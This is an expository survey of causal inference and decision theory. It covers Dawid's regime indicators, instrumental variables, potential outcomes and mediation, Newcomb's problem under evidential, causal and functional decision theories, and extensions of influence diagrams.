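where Pₐ is the distribution of the outcome r if one does a. Each act has its own sum, and no term combines the results of two acts. The harmless drug and the double-edged drug have the same recovery rates, so the doctor should treat with either one. The argument does assume that utility depends only on the act and on what actually happens.

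Dawid calls Pₐ *hypothetical*, because it concerns an act that nobody has yet performed. A counterfactual question comes after the act and supposes something contrary to known facts. The *potential-outcome* school, which follows the statistician Donald Rubin, instead starts from the two parts of the mapping variable R(T): R(1), the outcome with treatment, and R(0), the outcome without. Nobody can observe both, and the school's members call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Dawid thinks they created the problem by splitting one outcome into two.

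The objection is also metaphysical. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue that the pair of outcomes can exist before treatment only if the present state of the universe determines the future. Even then, they find it hard to account for external conditions that arise after treatment. The later dispute is mostly about whether the pair is meaningless, which one can deny while accepting that it is unnecessary for choosing a treatment.

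### A variable for the source of the data

A doctor who uses other doctors' records has to connect what happened to those patients with what would happen under a new decision. Dawid makes this connection with a *regime indicator* F, a variable with three values: "treat", "do not treat" and "observe". Under "observe", somebody else chooses the treatment in the usual way. In the first hospital, where severe illness made treatment more likely, the regimes are as follows.

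| Regime F | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 100% | 75% | none untreated |
| Do not treat | 0% | none treated | 60% |
| Observe | 50% | 66% | 72% |

The doctor could read the answer straight from the records if recovery were independent of the regime given treatment:

$$R \perp\!\!\!\perp F \mid T$$

In words, patients who receive a given treatment recover equally often whether a doctor chose it in the usual way or someone imposed it. This is false in the first hospital, where the recovery rates are 66% and 75% for one treatment and 72% and 60% for the other. However, the condition C is independent of F there, and recovery is independent of F given C and T. Together, these two weaker statements justify the adjustment formula.

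These are statements of *extended conditional independence*. Ordinary independence relates random variables, but F has no probabilities because nobody draws a regime at random. The statement means only that the same conditional probabilities for R apply in all three regimes. F must therefore stay on the right-hand side, as something given. With some care, the usual axioms of independence and d-separation still apply.

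In an *augmented graph*, F appears as a square node with an arrow into treatment. Consider the two smallest such graphs:

- F → T → R implies that R is independent of F given T, as when treatment affects recovery and nothing confounds the two.
- F → T ← R implies that R is independent of F, as when treatment has no effect on recovery.

Without F, the graphs T → R and T ← R are Markov equivalent. Adding F makes T an unshielded collider in the second graph but not the first, so the two causal directions imply different independences. However, these independences involve regimes for which the doctor may have no data.

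### An instrument and its arrows

If the hospital never recorded the condition, the doctor may still have an *instrumental variable*, which is associated with treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. The rota that assigns patients at random to one of two doctors can serve as the instrument Z, and U is the unrecorded condition. Arrows run from Z, U and F to T, and from U and T to R. Dawid reads exactly four statements from this graph.

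| Statement | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| (Z, U) is independent of F | Imposing a treatment changes neither the rota nor how ill patients were beforehand |
| U is independent of Z given F | Both doctors see equally ill patients |
| R is independent of Z given T, U and F | For equally ill patients on the same treatment, it does not matter which doctor they saw |
| R is independent of F given T and U | Nor does it matter whether a doctor chose the treatment or someone imposed it |

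The first and last statements connect the regimes. Without them, the analyst could learn about associations in the records but not about the effect of treatment.

Suppose one doctor treats 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, and another treats 70% and 10%. Overall, the first treats 60% of patients and the second 40%. Of all their patients, treated or not, 70.5% of the first doctor's and 67.5% of the second's recover. Dividing the 3-point difference in recovery by the 20-point difference in treatment gives 0.15, an effect of 15 points. This matches the true effect, 75% minus 60%, and the calculation does not use the patients' condition. The result is correct because the doctors' treatment rates differ by 20 points for both severe and mild cases. If they differed only for mild cases, the calculation would give 10 points, the effect for mild cases alone. In general, the four statements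 only put limits on the effect.

If nobody had recorded which doctor saw which patient, but one doctor wrote in blue ink and the other in black, the colour of the ink would satisfy all four statements. The same calculation would again give 15 points. Switching the pens would not change anyone's treatment, so Dawid warns against reading the arrow from Z to T as a causal effect. The diagram is equally correct if Z and T only share a common cause. Its causal content is limited to the independences that involve F.

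### Intended and received treatment

Dawid took such independences as given in his earlier work. In the foundations paper, he considers what could justify them, beginning with *exchangeability*. Suppose the headache sufferer, who is considering aspirin, finds other people with similar headaches who all took it. The sufferer is exchangeable with them if shuffling everyone's names would leave the probabilities of the headaches' durations unchanged. Bruno de Finetti's theorem then lets the sufferer treat the durations as independent draws from one unknown distribution, which can be estimated from the other people's headaches.

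This judgement depends on what the person knows. If evening headaches last longer and the list shows who had one, the names are no longer interchangeable. The sufferer could also compare today's headache with their own earlier ones, which might give a different distribution. Dawid concludes that there is no single objective distribution.

If doctors choose whom to treat, patients who were exchangeable before treatment may not be exchangeable afterwards. Dawid separates the *intended* treatment T\*, which the doctors choose, from the treatment T that the patient receives. Under the "observe" regime, the two are the same. Under the other regimes, T is whatever the regime imposes, but T\* is still a fact about the patient. *Distributional consistency*, which connects the regimes, means that patients whom the doctors intended to treat recover equally often whether the doctors carry out the plan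 or someone else imposes the same treatment.

| Doctors' intention | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Do not treat | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The choice of patients is *ignorable* if the intention gives no information about recovery once someone has imposed a treatment. It is not ignorable here, because the rows differ. No one could learn this from the records alone, which contain only the 0.66 and the 0.72. A doctor who assumes ignorability needs a reason from outside the data, and the best one is that a randomising device chose the patients.

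A randomised trial on similar patients would give the averages of the two columns, 0.75 and 0.60. Each row contains half the patients, so the missing figures are 2 × 0.75 − 0.66 = 0.84 and 2 × 0.60 − 0.72 = 0.48. Dawid and Senn prove that this calculation works for any treatment with two options, but they doubt that trial patients and recorded patients are ever similar enough.

The first row gives the "effect of treatment on the treated" as 18 points. This sounds like a counterfactual about people who have already had the drug. Dawid turns it into a hypothetical by asking about patients whom the doctors have chosen to treat but have not yet treated.

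### Splitting a node

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, welcome the addition of intended treatment (T\*) and use an example to show why the theory needs it. A maker of dietary supplements finds in a survey that its customers have lower cholesterol than other people. It hires a company to confirm this in a trial and hints that more work depends on the result. The company adjusts its measuring software until the trial agrees with the survey. Measured cholesterol is then independent of the regime given the supplement, as it would be in an honest study without confounding. Including T\* in the model distinguishes the two cases, because in the dishonest one the people who would have chosen the supplement still differ from the rest.

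Richardson and Robins are potential-outcome theorists, and in 2013 they had introduced a graph of their own, the *single-world intervention graph*. To build one for the patient:

1. Split the treatment node into a random half T and a fixed half t.
2. Leave the incoming arrow, from the condition, on the random half.
3. Move the outgoing arrow, to recovery, to the fixed half.
4. Relabel recovery as R(t), the outcome when someone sets treatment to t.

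The result is

T ← C → R(t) ← t

with the test X still hanging from C. The random half is the treatment the patient would naturally have had, which is Dawid's T\*. The fork at C leaves T and R(t) dependent, so treatment is not ignorable. Knowing C blocks the path, so it is ignorable among patients with the same condition, and the adjustment formula follows. There is one such graph for t = "treated" and another for t = "untreated". No graph contains both R(1) and R(0), hence "single-world".

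Richardson and Robins then remove the received treatment T from Dawid's graph and keep T\*. They describe this version as essentially equivalent to his theory and show that it matches their own graphs node for node. They also find a gap in his proofs, which treat several regime indicators as if they were random and independent. That step can fail for other non-random variables, but they show that his conclusions hold for regimes one can set freely.

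The remaining dispute is whether R(1) and R(0) are two variables belonging to one patient or labels for one variable under two regimes. The calculations are the same either way, so no choice of treatment depends on the answer.

### What Pearl would not give up

In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) agrees that Dawid's framework can handle interventions, including everything the do-calculus can. He objects that it rules out decisions tailored to individuals, questions about the causes of a past outcome, and much of *mediation analysis*, which divides an effect among the routes that produce it.

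Pearl also argues that people do not store causal knowledge as lists of independences. After 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still cannot be sure by looking at the four statements for an instrument that none is missing a symbol, though he has no such trouble with a graph. In his view, an arrow means that one variable "listens to" another or, more formally, that one is a function of the other and a disturbance. This definition gives meaning to "the moon causes tides" without requiring anyone to imagine moving the moon. He also sees little point in adding F if the graph must already contain causal knowledge before anyone can attach F correctly.

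Dawid replies that Pearl's graph is an augmented graph with the regime nodes left out. Nobody can judge whether its arrows are right without considering the missing nodes, and drawing them makes the assumptions harder to overlook. For the moon, he suggests looking for relationships that stay the same in different settings, such as Newton's laws, which hold for both tides and falling apples. On interventions, then, Pearl and Dawid differ about notation and about what a cause is, but given the same assumptions they would choose the same patients to treat.

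### Combining worlds that no experiment can combine

Potential-outcome theorists and Pearl also disagree about mediation analysis. Suppose a drug helps patients partly by lowering their fever, M. To isolate the rest of its effect, Pearl would ask how many patients would recover if they took the drug but their fever was what it would have been without the drug. In symbols this is R(1, M(0)), which combines the world with the drug and the world without it.

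Suppose that in an experiment that sets both drug and fever, 90% of patients on the drug recover if the fever goes and 50% if it stays. Without the drug, the fever goes in half the patients. Pearl's *mediation formula* gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% as the recovery rate if all patients took the drug but each one's fever did what it would have done without it. The formula assumes that whether a patient would recover on the drug at a given level of fever is independent of whether the fever would have gone without the drug.

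If that assumption is false, the answer could be anything from 40% to 100%. It would be 100% if every patient whose fever would go without the drug recovers when the fever goes, and every patient whose fever would stay without the drug recovers even when it stays. Both conditions are compatible with the experiment's results of 90% and 50%.

The assumption follows if the disturbances in a structural causal model are independent of each other, as *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) contrasts this model with Robins's older one, which restricts only outcomes under the same intervention. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) describes how researchers could in principle check such a restriction by recording a variable just before assigning the treatment and the response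 just after. *Causal Inference* points out that assumptions across worlds remain untestable even when treatment is randomly assigned.

Richardson and Robins object that independent disturbances bring in a vast number of these assumptions, most of them unnecessary, and yield causal quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could measure. The objection is strong where someone means to act on the 70%. A company might use that figure to decide whether to develop a version of the drug that does not affect fever. Once that version existed, an ordinary trial could make the assumption unnecessary.

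### When the choice of treatment changes

Counterfactuals can change a decision if people care about them directly. Dawid and Senn use an example from Scott Mueller and Pearl. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. Among men who choose for themselves, 70% take the treatment, 49% take it and recover, and 21% decline it and recover.

Men who choose the treatment and recover already account for the full 49% recovery rate among treated men in the trial, so men who would decline it never recover if treated. By the same reasoning, men who would choose it never recover without it. The treatment therefore saves 49% of men and prevents the recovery of 21%.

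A doctor who does not know what a patient would choose, and who weighs a harm three times as heavily as a benefit, would withhold the treatment, because three times the 21% of men harmed is more than the 49% who benefit. As a result, 21% of the men would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided", but they chose the weight of three themselves. With a weight of two, which Mueller and Pearl had used in a similar case, the doctor would treat.

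Letting each man choose is better than either policy, since 70% then recover. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use this to answer Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect the harm. They prove that trial data and records together imply harm to some individuals exactly when the same data imply harm on average among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would not, so a doctor can look for such harm without mentioning counterfactuals.

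The theorem is about detecting harm and does not settle how much an undetectable harm should count. The drug in the patient example helps both of the doctors' groups on average, by 18 and 12 points, so neither kind of analysis detects harm. Yet the double-edged drug would prevent the recovery of 25% of patients and cause the recovery of 40%. A doctor who gave harm triple weight would use the harmless drug and refuse the double-edged one, but could not learn from any trial of treatment and recovery which drug it was.

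Whether to give harm that extra weight is a question about values. In their original article, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud warn that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight will in general lead to more deaths. They also doubt that such a policy fits medical ethics and legal practice as naturally as its supporters suggest. In court, however, the law may make compensation depend on whether the exposure was responsible. The judge must then answer a counterfactual question, and Dawid's argument that one distribution per act is enough does not apply. Dawid has co-written a paper on the probability of causation for a law journal.

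Sander Beckers offers a compromise in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. He agrees with Dawid that a model should contain only variables that stand for something real, and that the world need not be deterministic. He agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have probabilities. He argues that if a model includes every real cause and the rest is pure chance, the outcomes under different treatments must be independent.

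Suppose the patient's condition and treatment were the only causes of recovery. The probability that the patient would recover if treated but not otherwise would then be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for a severe case and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a mild one. The average is 0.27, whereas a trial leaves open any value from 0.15 to 0.40. But this figure depends on the list of causes being complete, which Beckers admits may be very hard to establish. His best candidates for systems with a complete list are those that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

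## When an act is evidence about its own causes, from 1994

Dawid's decision-maker assigns no probability to her own choice. Influence diagrams also leave decisions without probabilities, and only information arcs lead into a decision node. These conventions amount to a claim about the world, namely that once the decision-maker has taken account of her observations, her choice is evidence only about things it affects.

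The claim is false of the doctors in the first hospital's records, because their choice to treat was good evidence of a severe condition. It can also be false of a doctor who is deciding now. If she leans towards treatment because the patient looks grey, her leaning is evidence about the patient's condition. An analyst can repair the diagram by adding a node for the patient's colour and an information arc from it to treatment. But this does not help if the doctor's choice is still evidence about the condition after she has observed everything she can.

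In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) finds two principles behind the convention. The first is that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the act, because the agent is about to choose it herself. The second is that acts are *exogenous*, meaning they have no causes in the model. The second principle follows from the first, since a variable with parents needs a probability for each setting of its parents. By d-separation, the act is then independent of everything that is not its descendant.

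### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a choice that breaks this rule is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone.

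The prediction comes first, so the choice cannot cause it. The agent does not know the prediction, so it cannot cause her choice. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore explain the correlation by a common cause, the agent's disposition to take one box or two:

prediction ← disposition → choice

Arrows also run from the prediction and the choice to the money. One way to evaluate an option is to condition on it, leaving this graph as it is. The choice sits below the disposition, so it is evidence about the disposition and, through that, about the prediction:

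$$EU(\text{one box})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{both})=0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=11{,}000$$

The alternative is to intervene on the choice, which deletes the arrow from the disposition to the choice. The choice then has no parents, as in an influence diagram. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

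Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent should condition on the act and so take one box, while under *causal decision theory* she should intervene on it and so take both. With these sums of money, conditioning favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the theories conflict even if the predictor is far from perfect.

Causal theorists point out that the contents of the box are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Evidential theorists reply that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves a millionaire. The evidential theory looks worse in other problems. In one, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, so conditioning on it seems to favour abstaining, although abstaining would not prevent cancer.

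The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to remove the conflict in 1982. If the gene affects smoking only through the desire to smoke, and the smoker knows her own desires, then the path from gene to act is blocked. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer, as they do once the diagram includes the grey patient's colour. Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices* why this does not always work. A predictor might base the prediction partly on whether the agent will follow through on her inclination. Her choice would then still be relevant to the prediction, even if she knew her inclination.

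Savage's theory does not settle which calculation to use. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) argues that his scheme cannot properly represent Newcomb's problem, because it requires a probability distribution for each act and it is unclear which distribution is right. Dawid's formula also requires these distributions. An influence diagram can give the evidential answer if an analyst draws an arrow from the choice to the prediction and puts the 99% in the prediction's table. The original rules allow this because the arrow need not be causal. Under Heckerman and Shachter's definition, however, the prediction is unresponsive to the choice, so the arrow would be a mistake.

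### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek (1994) argued that evidential and causal decision theorists can follow the same rule, which is to maximise conditional expected utility. The two groups differ over whether to condition on an event, such as taking one box, or on an action that brings the event about.

To represent such an action, one adds a node I with an arrow into the choice, much like Dawid's regime indicator but with probabilities of its own. Apart from a path blocked at the money, the only path from I to the prediction is

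I → choice ← disposition → prediction

The choice is a collider, so I is independent of the prediction. Conditioning on I therefore leaves the probability of the million at q, while conditioning on the choice moves it to 99% or 1%. On this account, the causal theorist believes that deciding is an intervention, and the evidential theorist believes it is not. Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek take no position on which belief an agent should have.

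An agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to think that she is intervening, since that would make her one of the few people whose choices the predictor cannot foresee. Suppose that she is intervening with probability w, whichever option she takes, and that otherwise the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she conditions on her choice, the expected payoff from taking one box exceeds that from taking both by 980,000(1 − w) − 1,000 dollars. She would have to be more than about 99.9% sure that she was intervening for taking both boxes to be better.

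Stern describes how those who would take both boxes can reply. They can hold that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she is not intervening, even though it is likely. The reply is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on a theory of free choice that has little to do with the boxes or the money.

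In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the necessary interventions always exist. He imagines that the disposition fully determines the choice, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because he sees the disposition imperfectly. There is then no independent cause to serve as I, yet the agent still has a decision to make, as a robot running a fixed program would. Alternatively, random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles might sometimes move her hand to one box. These would be interventions in the technical sense, but she does not control them, so they are a poor guide to what she should do.

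### Foreknowledge and uncertain chances

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's approach to agents with crystal balls or time machines. Knowledge of the future causes trouble even if every choice is an intervention. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. The graph is

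I → smoking → low weight ← genetic condition

where I is her decision. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, and that babies are underweight exactly when they have it or their mother smokes. If she abstains, her underweight baby must have the condition. If she smokes, the probability is only 10%. Conditioning on I therefore recommends smoking, which cannot change the baby's genes. The decision has no causes in the graph, but the oracle's news concerns a collider, which makes the decision and the condition dependent. An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent this problem at all, because an information arc from the baby's weight to the decision would complete a cycle.

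A more common difficulty is that people are unsure of the probabilities in their graphs. Stern imagines two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. One gives an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai. The other gives 40% for each. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a 60% probability of bad air. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes the first forecaster twice as credible as the second, so the probability of bad air rises to about 67%. Rain in New Orleans is therefore evidence of bad air in Shanghai, even though the two events are causally unconnected.

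Schwarz applies the same reasoning to a choice. Suppose that an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. Under one, a certain intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9. Under the other, each has probability 0.1. The two are independent under both hypotheses, but conditioning on the intervention raises the probability of the outcome from 0.5 to

$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.1=0.82$$

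An agent who followed Glymour and Meek's rule would choose the intervention for a benefit it does not produce.

*Correlation, Causation, and Choice* briefly describes two repairs that Stern offers. *Chance transparency* requires an agent who makes a genuine choice to be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. All the hypotheses then give her choice the same probability, so it cannot favour one over another. This condition resolves the forecaster cases but not the oracle case. *Chance indifference* also requires every option to have an equal chance. Stern uses it to justify a different way of learning from the oracle, in which the agent updates on an intervention that produces the low weight, rather than on the low weight itself.

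Chance indifference is very hard to satisfy. People usually come to a decision with some inclination. And if the chance of each option were one half until the moment of choice, no predictor could be right 99% of the time. Stern accepts that someone might reject such constraints, and suggests that this could be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.

An earlier proposal by Stern avoids the constraints. The agent calculates the expected utility of an intervention under each causal hypothesis, then averages the results, weighting each by her credence in that hypothesis before the choice. Schwarz thinks this makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use one hypothesis on which the opaque box is full and another on which it is empty. Taking both boxes gains her an extra $1,000 under each, even if she conditions on the act in the ordinary way. The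 result is close to the causal decision theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s. This approach still assumes that the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed while she compares her options, which evidential theorists deny.

### A graph that includes the deliberation

Spohn supported taking both boxes from 1976 but later changed sides, while still claiming to be a causal decision theorist. He separates the act from the decision, meaning the state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention and causes the act. A *reflexive* decision model has a node for each. Spohn compares two such graphs for Newcomb's problem:

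- prediction ← unknown cause → decision → act
- prediction ← decision → act

Eells used the first graph. An agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn prefers the second graph, in which the predictor detects the decision itself. If the decision fixes the act and the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected payoff is $990,000 for deciding to take one box and $11,000 for deciding to take both. Every arrow is causal and runs forwards in time.

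Spohn thinks the argument is clearest in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the reward does not depend on whether she drinks. By noon she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, she seems unable to form the intention. In Spohn's graph, a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Someone who has truly decided will not reconsider, so she gets the money and then drinks.

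In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) instead concludes from the same two puzzles that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. An agent who could decide on one box and then take both would expect $991,000. Spohn's models exclude this option by definition, because each act has one decision as its only parent. The models therefore describe an agent who can bind herself, but they do not show that an agent who can still reconsider should refuse to reconsider.

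Timing is a bigger problem. In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so a decision she makes then cannot affect the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. In the same way, people already have beliefs about whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. If the agent is still undecided when she reaches the boxes, his graph is wrong for her.

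Spohn also shows how to remove the decision node and recover an ordinary diagram. The decision is the common cause of the act and the prediction, so once it is removed, they need an arrow between them. If the arrow ran forwards in time, from prediction to act, making the act exogenous would delete it, and taking both boxes would come out as the better choice. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow runs from act to prediction. He treats it as left over from the removed decision, not as backward causation, and argues that the timing of a decision's side effect should make no difference. So an influence diagram with an arrow from choice to prediction, which looks mistaken, can give the right answer provided that the larger graph it was derived from is correct.

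### Choosing the output of a procedure

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that agents treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output with the best results. If the predictor computes the same function, a different output would mean a different prediction. Yudkowsky's earlier *Timeless Decision Theory* adds nodes to a causal graph for computations that several agents or machines may carry out.

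MacDermott and colleagues represent such theories by giving each variable an extra parent, which stands for the rule that sets its probabilities. For a choice, this parent is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the choice and the prediction, so intervening on the rule favours taking one box. This requires only ordinary causation, because a predictor who studies the agent is responding to something physical about her.

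Their example of a problem that needs more is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical source code. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a physical graph, the shared code is a common cause of the two programs' behaviour, and changing how one copy runs does not affect the other. In a logical graph, both copies compute the same function, so an arrow runs from one program's rule to the other's. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect their code.

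They also consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if he expects the agent to take only one box after seeing the money. In an *updateless* theory, the agent evaluates a whole decision rule without conditioning on what it has seen.

| Theory | Sets or conditions on | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
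| Evidential | conditions on the act | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | sets the act | both | both | defect |
| Updateless causal | sets the rule in a physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | sets the rule in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, an agent whose rule is to take both expects $11,000, while one whose rule is to take only one box if she sees the million expects $990,010. Following the second rule means leaving behind $1,000 in plain view, which Schwarz considers irrational even though the people who do it usually end up richer.

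The last column depends on an arrow that nobody knows how to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no formal theory of logical causality explains how an agent could learn, from observation or experiment, what would happen if a function had a different output. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the relation "subjunctive dependence", but having a name for it does not help an analyst decide where to draw the arrows. Two copies of one program are an easy case, but it is much less clear whether two people who reason in roughly the same way are computing the same function.

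*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory fails to recommend one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The recommendation depends heavily on how the predictor works. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory would earn people the most if a policymaker could make everyone follow it. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, imposing a theory does not change the predictions, and causal decision theory earns $1,000 more than evidential decision theory. If the predictor reads eye movements or brain activity, the imposed theory may affect the predictions. With the usual sums, evidential decision theory earns more if switching everyone from causal to evidential decision theory would lower the chance of a two-box prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

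Sjölander's comparison is relevant to someone choosing how to educate people or design machines, but an agent already at the boxes may reasonably ask a different question. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment for each question. If researchers assign acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee them, the people who take both boxes will average $1,000 more than those who take one. If researchers assign decision rules at random before the prediction, and the predictor remains 99% accurate, the people with the one-box rule will average $979,000 more.

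Both camps can accept these results, which follow by calculation once they agree on a graph and on which node the agent sets. But the graph does not show whether a deliberating agent sets her act or her rule. Anyone who draws an influence diagram whose decision node has no parents, and no arrow to the prediction, has already assumed that she sets only the act.

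## What a graph over fixed variables cannot express, 1988 to 2026

An analyst chooses a graph's variables before drawing any arrows or assigning any probabilities. This choice implicitly fixes the state space as every combination of the variables' values, which fits many real problems badly. It can also change the graph's advice, as when an analyst adds a node for the agent's decision rule in Newcomb's problem. Since 1988 researchers have modified the graphs to address one difficulty at a time, and since 2021 a few have tried starting from possible worlds instead of variables.

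### Variables that others determine

Suppose a hospital treats exactly the patients who test positive, and the drug sometimes causes a rash. Across all patients, a rash is evidence of treatment, and so it bears on the chance of recovery. Among patients with a positive test it has no such bearing, because all of them had the drug. D-separation misses this independence. The path

rash ← treatment → recovery

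counts as active, because treatment is not among the known variables.

Geiger and Pearl describe a stronger criterion, *ID-separation*, which they credit to Geiger and Verma's 1988 work. Under this criterion, the known variables also close a path if they fix the value of a non-collider on it. Here the test result fixes the treatment, so the path closes.

The expert's list of judgements also becomes stronger because, given its parents, a deterministic variable is independent of all other variables, including its own effects, and not just the earlier ones. ID-separation finds exactly the independences that follow from this stronger list, as d-separation does for an ordinary one.

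D-separation takes into account that a variable is a function of its parents, but not which function, as Mayer (2024) notes in *A Theory of Structural Independence*. For example, rain and a broken pipe are dependent given that the pavement is wet, but independent given that it is dry, because a dry pavement rules out both. The graph cannot show this difference, since d-separation depends only on whether the pavement's condition is known, not on what it is.

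### Independence for some values only

A cause may also matter only in some circumstances. Suppose the drug comes in a high and a low dose. Recovery then has three parents (condition, treatment and dose), so its table has eight numbers. But the dose makes no difference to an untreated patient, so at most six of them are distinct.

In 1996 Craig Boutilier, Nir Friedman, Moisés Goldszmidt and Daphne Koller named this *context-specific independence* and proposed writing the table as a small tree. The tree for recovery branches on treatment first, and on dose only for treated patients. One finds the independences in a given context by deleting the arrows that have no effect there and then applying d-separation. For untreated patients, this means deleting the arrow from dose to recovery.

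### Options that disappear and tests in any order

The implicit state space includes "untreated, high dose", even though an untreated patient has no dose. Decision problems often produce such impossible combinations. In an example from Bielza and colleagues, an electricity company can build a conventional reactor, an advanced reactor or neither. It can first pay $1 billion to test the advanced design. If the result is bad, the regulator will not license an advanced reactor.

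A decision tree for this problem has 21 scenarios because it includes each branch only where it can occur. The ordinary influence diagram needs an artificial result, "no result", for a company that skips the test, and a huge penalty for building an advanced reactor after a bad result. With these additions, it has 144 joint configurations.

James Smith and colleagues proposed one remedy, the *conditional distribution tree*, which keeps the graph but replaces each table with a tree of the cases that can arise. The tree for the building decision omits the advanced reactor from the options after a bad result, so the analyst can drop the penalty, but the artificial "no result" remains. The best policy is to run the test, then build the advanced reactor after an excellent result and the conventional one otherwise. Its expected profit is $8.13 billion, compared with $7.76 billion without the test.

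The order of the decisions may also be left to the decision maker. A doctor who suspects diabetes can order a blood test, a cheaper urine test, both in either order, or neither. An ordinary influence diagram requires a fixed order, so the analyst has to define the decisions as "first test" and "second test". Each decision then has three options and five possible results, and each additional kind of test increases both numbers.

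Finn Jensen and Marta Vomlelová's *unconstrained influence diagram* has one yes-or-no decision for each test and does not fix the order of the decisions. Solving the diagram determines both the order and the choices, so whether the doctor does one test can depend on the result of the other. For example, the best plan may be to do the urine test first, and the blood test only if the urine test is positive.

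The extra freedom makes the diagram harder to solve, since even ten tests have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Treating it as a limited-memory diagram would be faster but can give a worse answer. If neither test is worth its cost alone, single policy updating may return a plan with no tests instead of the two-step plan. Some constraints remain awkward to express in all these notations. Bielza and colleagues give the example of a risky treatment that a patient may have at most twice, and only with a control treatment before and after it.

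### Setting an ambiguous variable

Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which people have long regarded as protective. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used it to show that an intervention on a variable may have no single effect. Treat the total as the sum of the two, and suppose that a person's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is

$$10+\frac{L-2H}{10}$$

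where L and H are the levels of LDL and HDL. Someone with 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL has a total of 200 and a risk of 15%. Someone with 120 and 80 has the same total and a risk of 6%. "Set total cholesterol to 200" could therefore lead to either risk, depending on how a doctor does it.

Conditioning on the total gives a definite probability of heart disease because the population determines how common each mix is. If two thirds of the people with a total of 200 have the first mix and one third have the second, 12% of them get heart disease. An intervention on the total leaves the mix open until someone specifies the method.

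Research on *causal abstraction* asks when a coarse model can stand in for a detailed one. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a condition in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern developed stricter versions in 2019. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the coarse model:

$$\tau\big(P_{do(i)}\big)=P_{do(\omega(i))}$$

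Here τ maps detailed configurations to coarse ones, and ω maps each permitted detailed intervention i to a coarse one. Setting the levels to 150 and 50 corresponds to "set the total to 200", and so does setting them to 120 and 80. These two interventions lead to different risks, so no coarse model that uses the total can satisfy the condition.

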